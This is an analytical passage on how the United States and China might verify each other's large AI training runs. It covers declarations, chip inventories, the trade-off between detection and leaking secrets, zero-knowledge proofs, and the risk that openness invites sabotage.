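The computer scientist Mark Daley examined a much more demanding agreement in August 2026. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China must declare in advance, and let the other side monitor, any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on certain types of chip. Neither has to stop or slow its research, since the aim is only to give warning.

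National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A technical body under joint control would receive short reports based on these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the inventories showed that a Chinese company had 100,000 of the relevant chips but its reports accounted for only 70,000, the technical body could ask for limited access to find out how the rest were being used. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and how they would respond.

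The agreement could correct a mistaken belief that a silent rival is conducting an enormous training run. It would be less useful against a secret cluster or a run divided among several companies or countries. Better training methods would also weaken it. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a model exactly at today's limit with a thirty-sixth as much computing in two years, and would not have to declare the new model. Daley also points out that monitors must detect a prohibited run before it ends, because by then somebody may have copied the model.

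Monitors might also learn how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, which data centres do national security work, and how a laboratory organises its research. Even brief, regular reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite photographs and data on hiring and power use. They could also store the reports and study them later with better AI.

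Daley argues that better analysis can make agreement harder. In a hypothetical example, the United States will sign only if China's reports give it at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared training run. China will sign only if the same reports give the United States at most a 30 per cent chance of predicting when China's next major model will be ready.

| Frequency of reports | Chance of detecting a run, older tools | Chance of predicting the model, older tools | Chance of detecting a run, better tools | Chance of predicting the model, better tools |
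|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 15% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Monthly | 40% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| Weekly | 65% | 25% | 80% | 70% |

With the older tools, both countries can accept weekly reports. With the better tools, weekly reports reveal too much, quarterly reports allow too little detection, and monthly reports have both problems. The Americans are now better at catching cheats on every schedule, but the two countries can no longer agree on one, because the new tools improve prediction more than detection. Tools that improved detection more than prediction would make agreement easier.

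The required chance of detection is also a political choice. During the negotiations to ban nuclear tests, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and engineers could not say how much of that risk a government should accept. Daley expects similar arguments about how small a training run the monitors must be able to detect. If Washington demands more certainty, Beijing will have to allow more access, which will make it more afraid of spying and more eager to restrict the monitors.

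Daley proposes "filterability", which means that monitors should be able to get proof of compliance without getting the surrounding secrets. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore everything else. The covers over warheads in New START inspections served the same purpose.

The nearest equivalent for AI may be a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory might use one to prove that a run stayed below the limit without showing its code or data. The proof would not cover chips outside the monitoring system, and it could not hide facts that the agreement requires countries to declare, such as the start of a large run.

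No one has demonstrated filterability against a determined state. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, and he suggests that the two countries test possible systems together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but took two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial ones.

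### Publishing the methods

Full openness would include the methods and code that laboratories use to train their models. This would correct rivals' misjudgments of how much a laboratory gets out of its computers, which satellites and chip counts cannot do. If every laboratory used the same published methods, the number of chips it had would become a much better guide to its capability.

Publication would also reveal most of what a leader knows that its rivals do not. Bostrom's worry about a tighter race applies most strongly here, since a competitor could use the methods immediately. Publishing methods after a delay would protect some of the lead, but rivals would still have to guess about the newest work. Kokotajlo wants outside scientists to be able to study the latest models and question the safety case. He does not propose publishing everything, and the scientists can do this work without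 full instructions for building the models.

### Why a leader might refuse

A country that expects to win a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival. Daley admits that his agreement is plausible only if both sides doubt that a small lead will last, and if they would gain less from hiding a run than they would lose in an emergency response to a surprise. Suppose the American government thinks that secrecy adds 20 percentage points to its chance of a monopoly worth 100. It would give up an expected value of 20 by declaring its runs, so it would join only if China's warnings and a calmer China were worth more than that.

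The race models suggest that disclosure is safest when a small lead does not decide the race, which is also when the leader loses least by agreeing to it. The best time to negotiate may therefore be early, before either government is convinced it is about to win. In their work on arms control, Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants an agreement may refuse one if the monitors would learn too much.

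A project that others can see is also easier to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would attack a rival's AI project if it seemed about to give that rival dominance. The attacks might begin with covert cyber operations and go as far as bombing data centres. The three think this threat could deter any state from seeking dominance. But a government that seeks it anyway, or fears that a rival will think it does, has a reason to hide where and when it trains its models.

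Declarations would help some attackers more than others. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are, so a military planner choosing missile targets would gain little. A hacker would gain more from knowing which cluster was about to start an important run. The governments could declare the size and month of a run without naming the site, but monitors would then find the declaration harder to check.

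A secret project can still be attacked, because a rival that cannot tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance might attack either. But accepting inspections has not always protected a project. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was subject to inspections.
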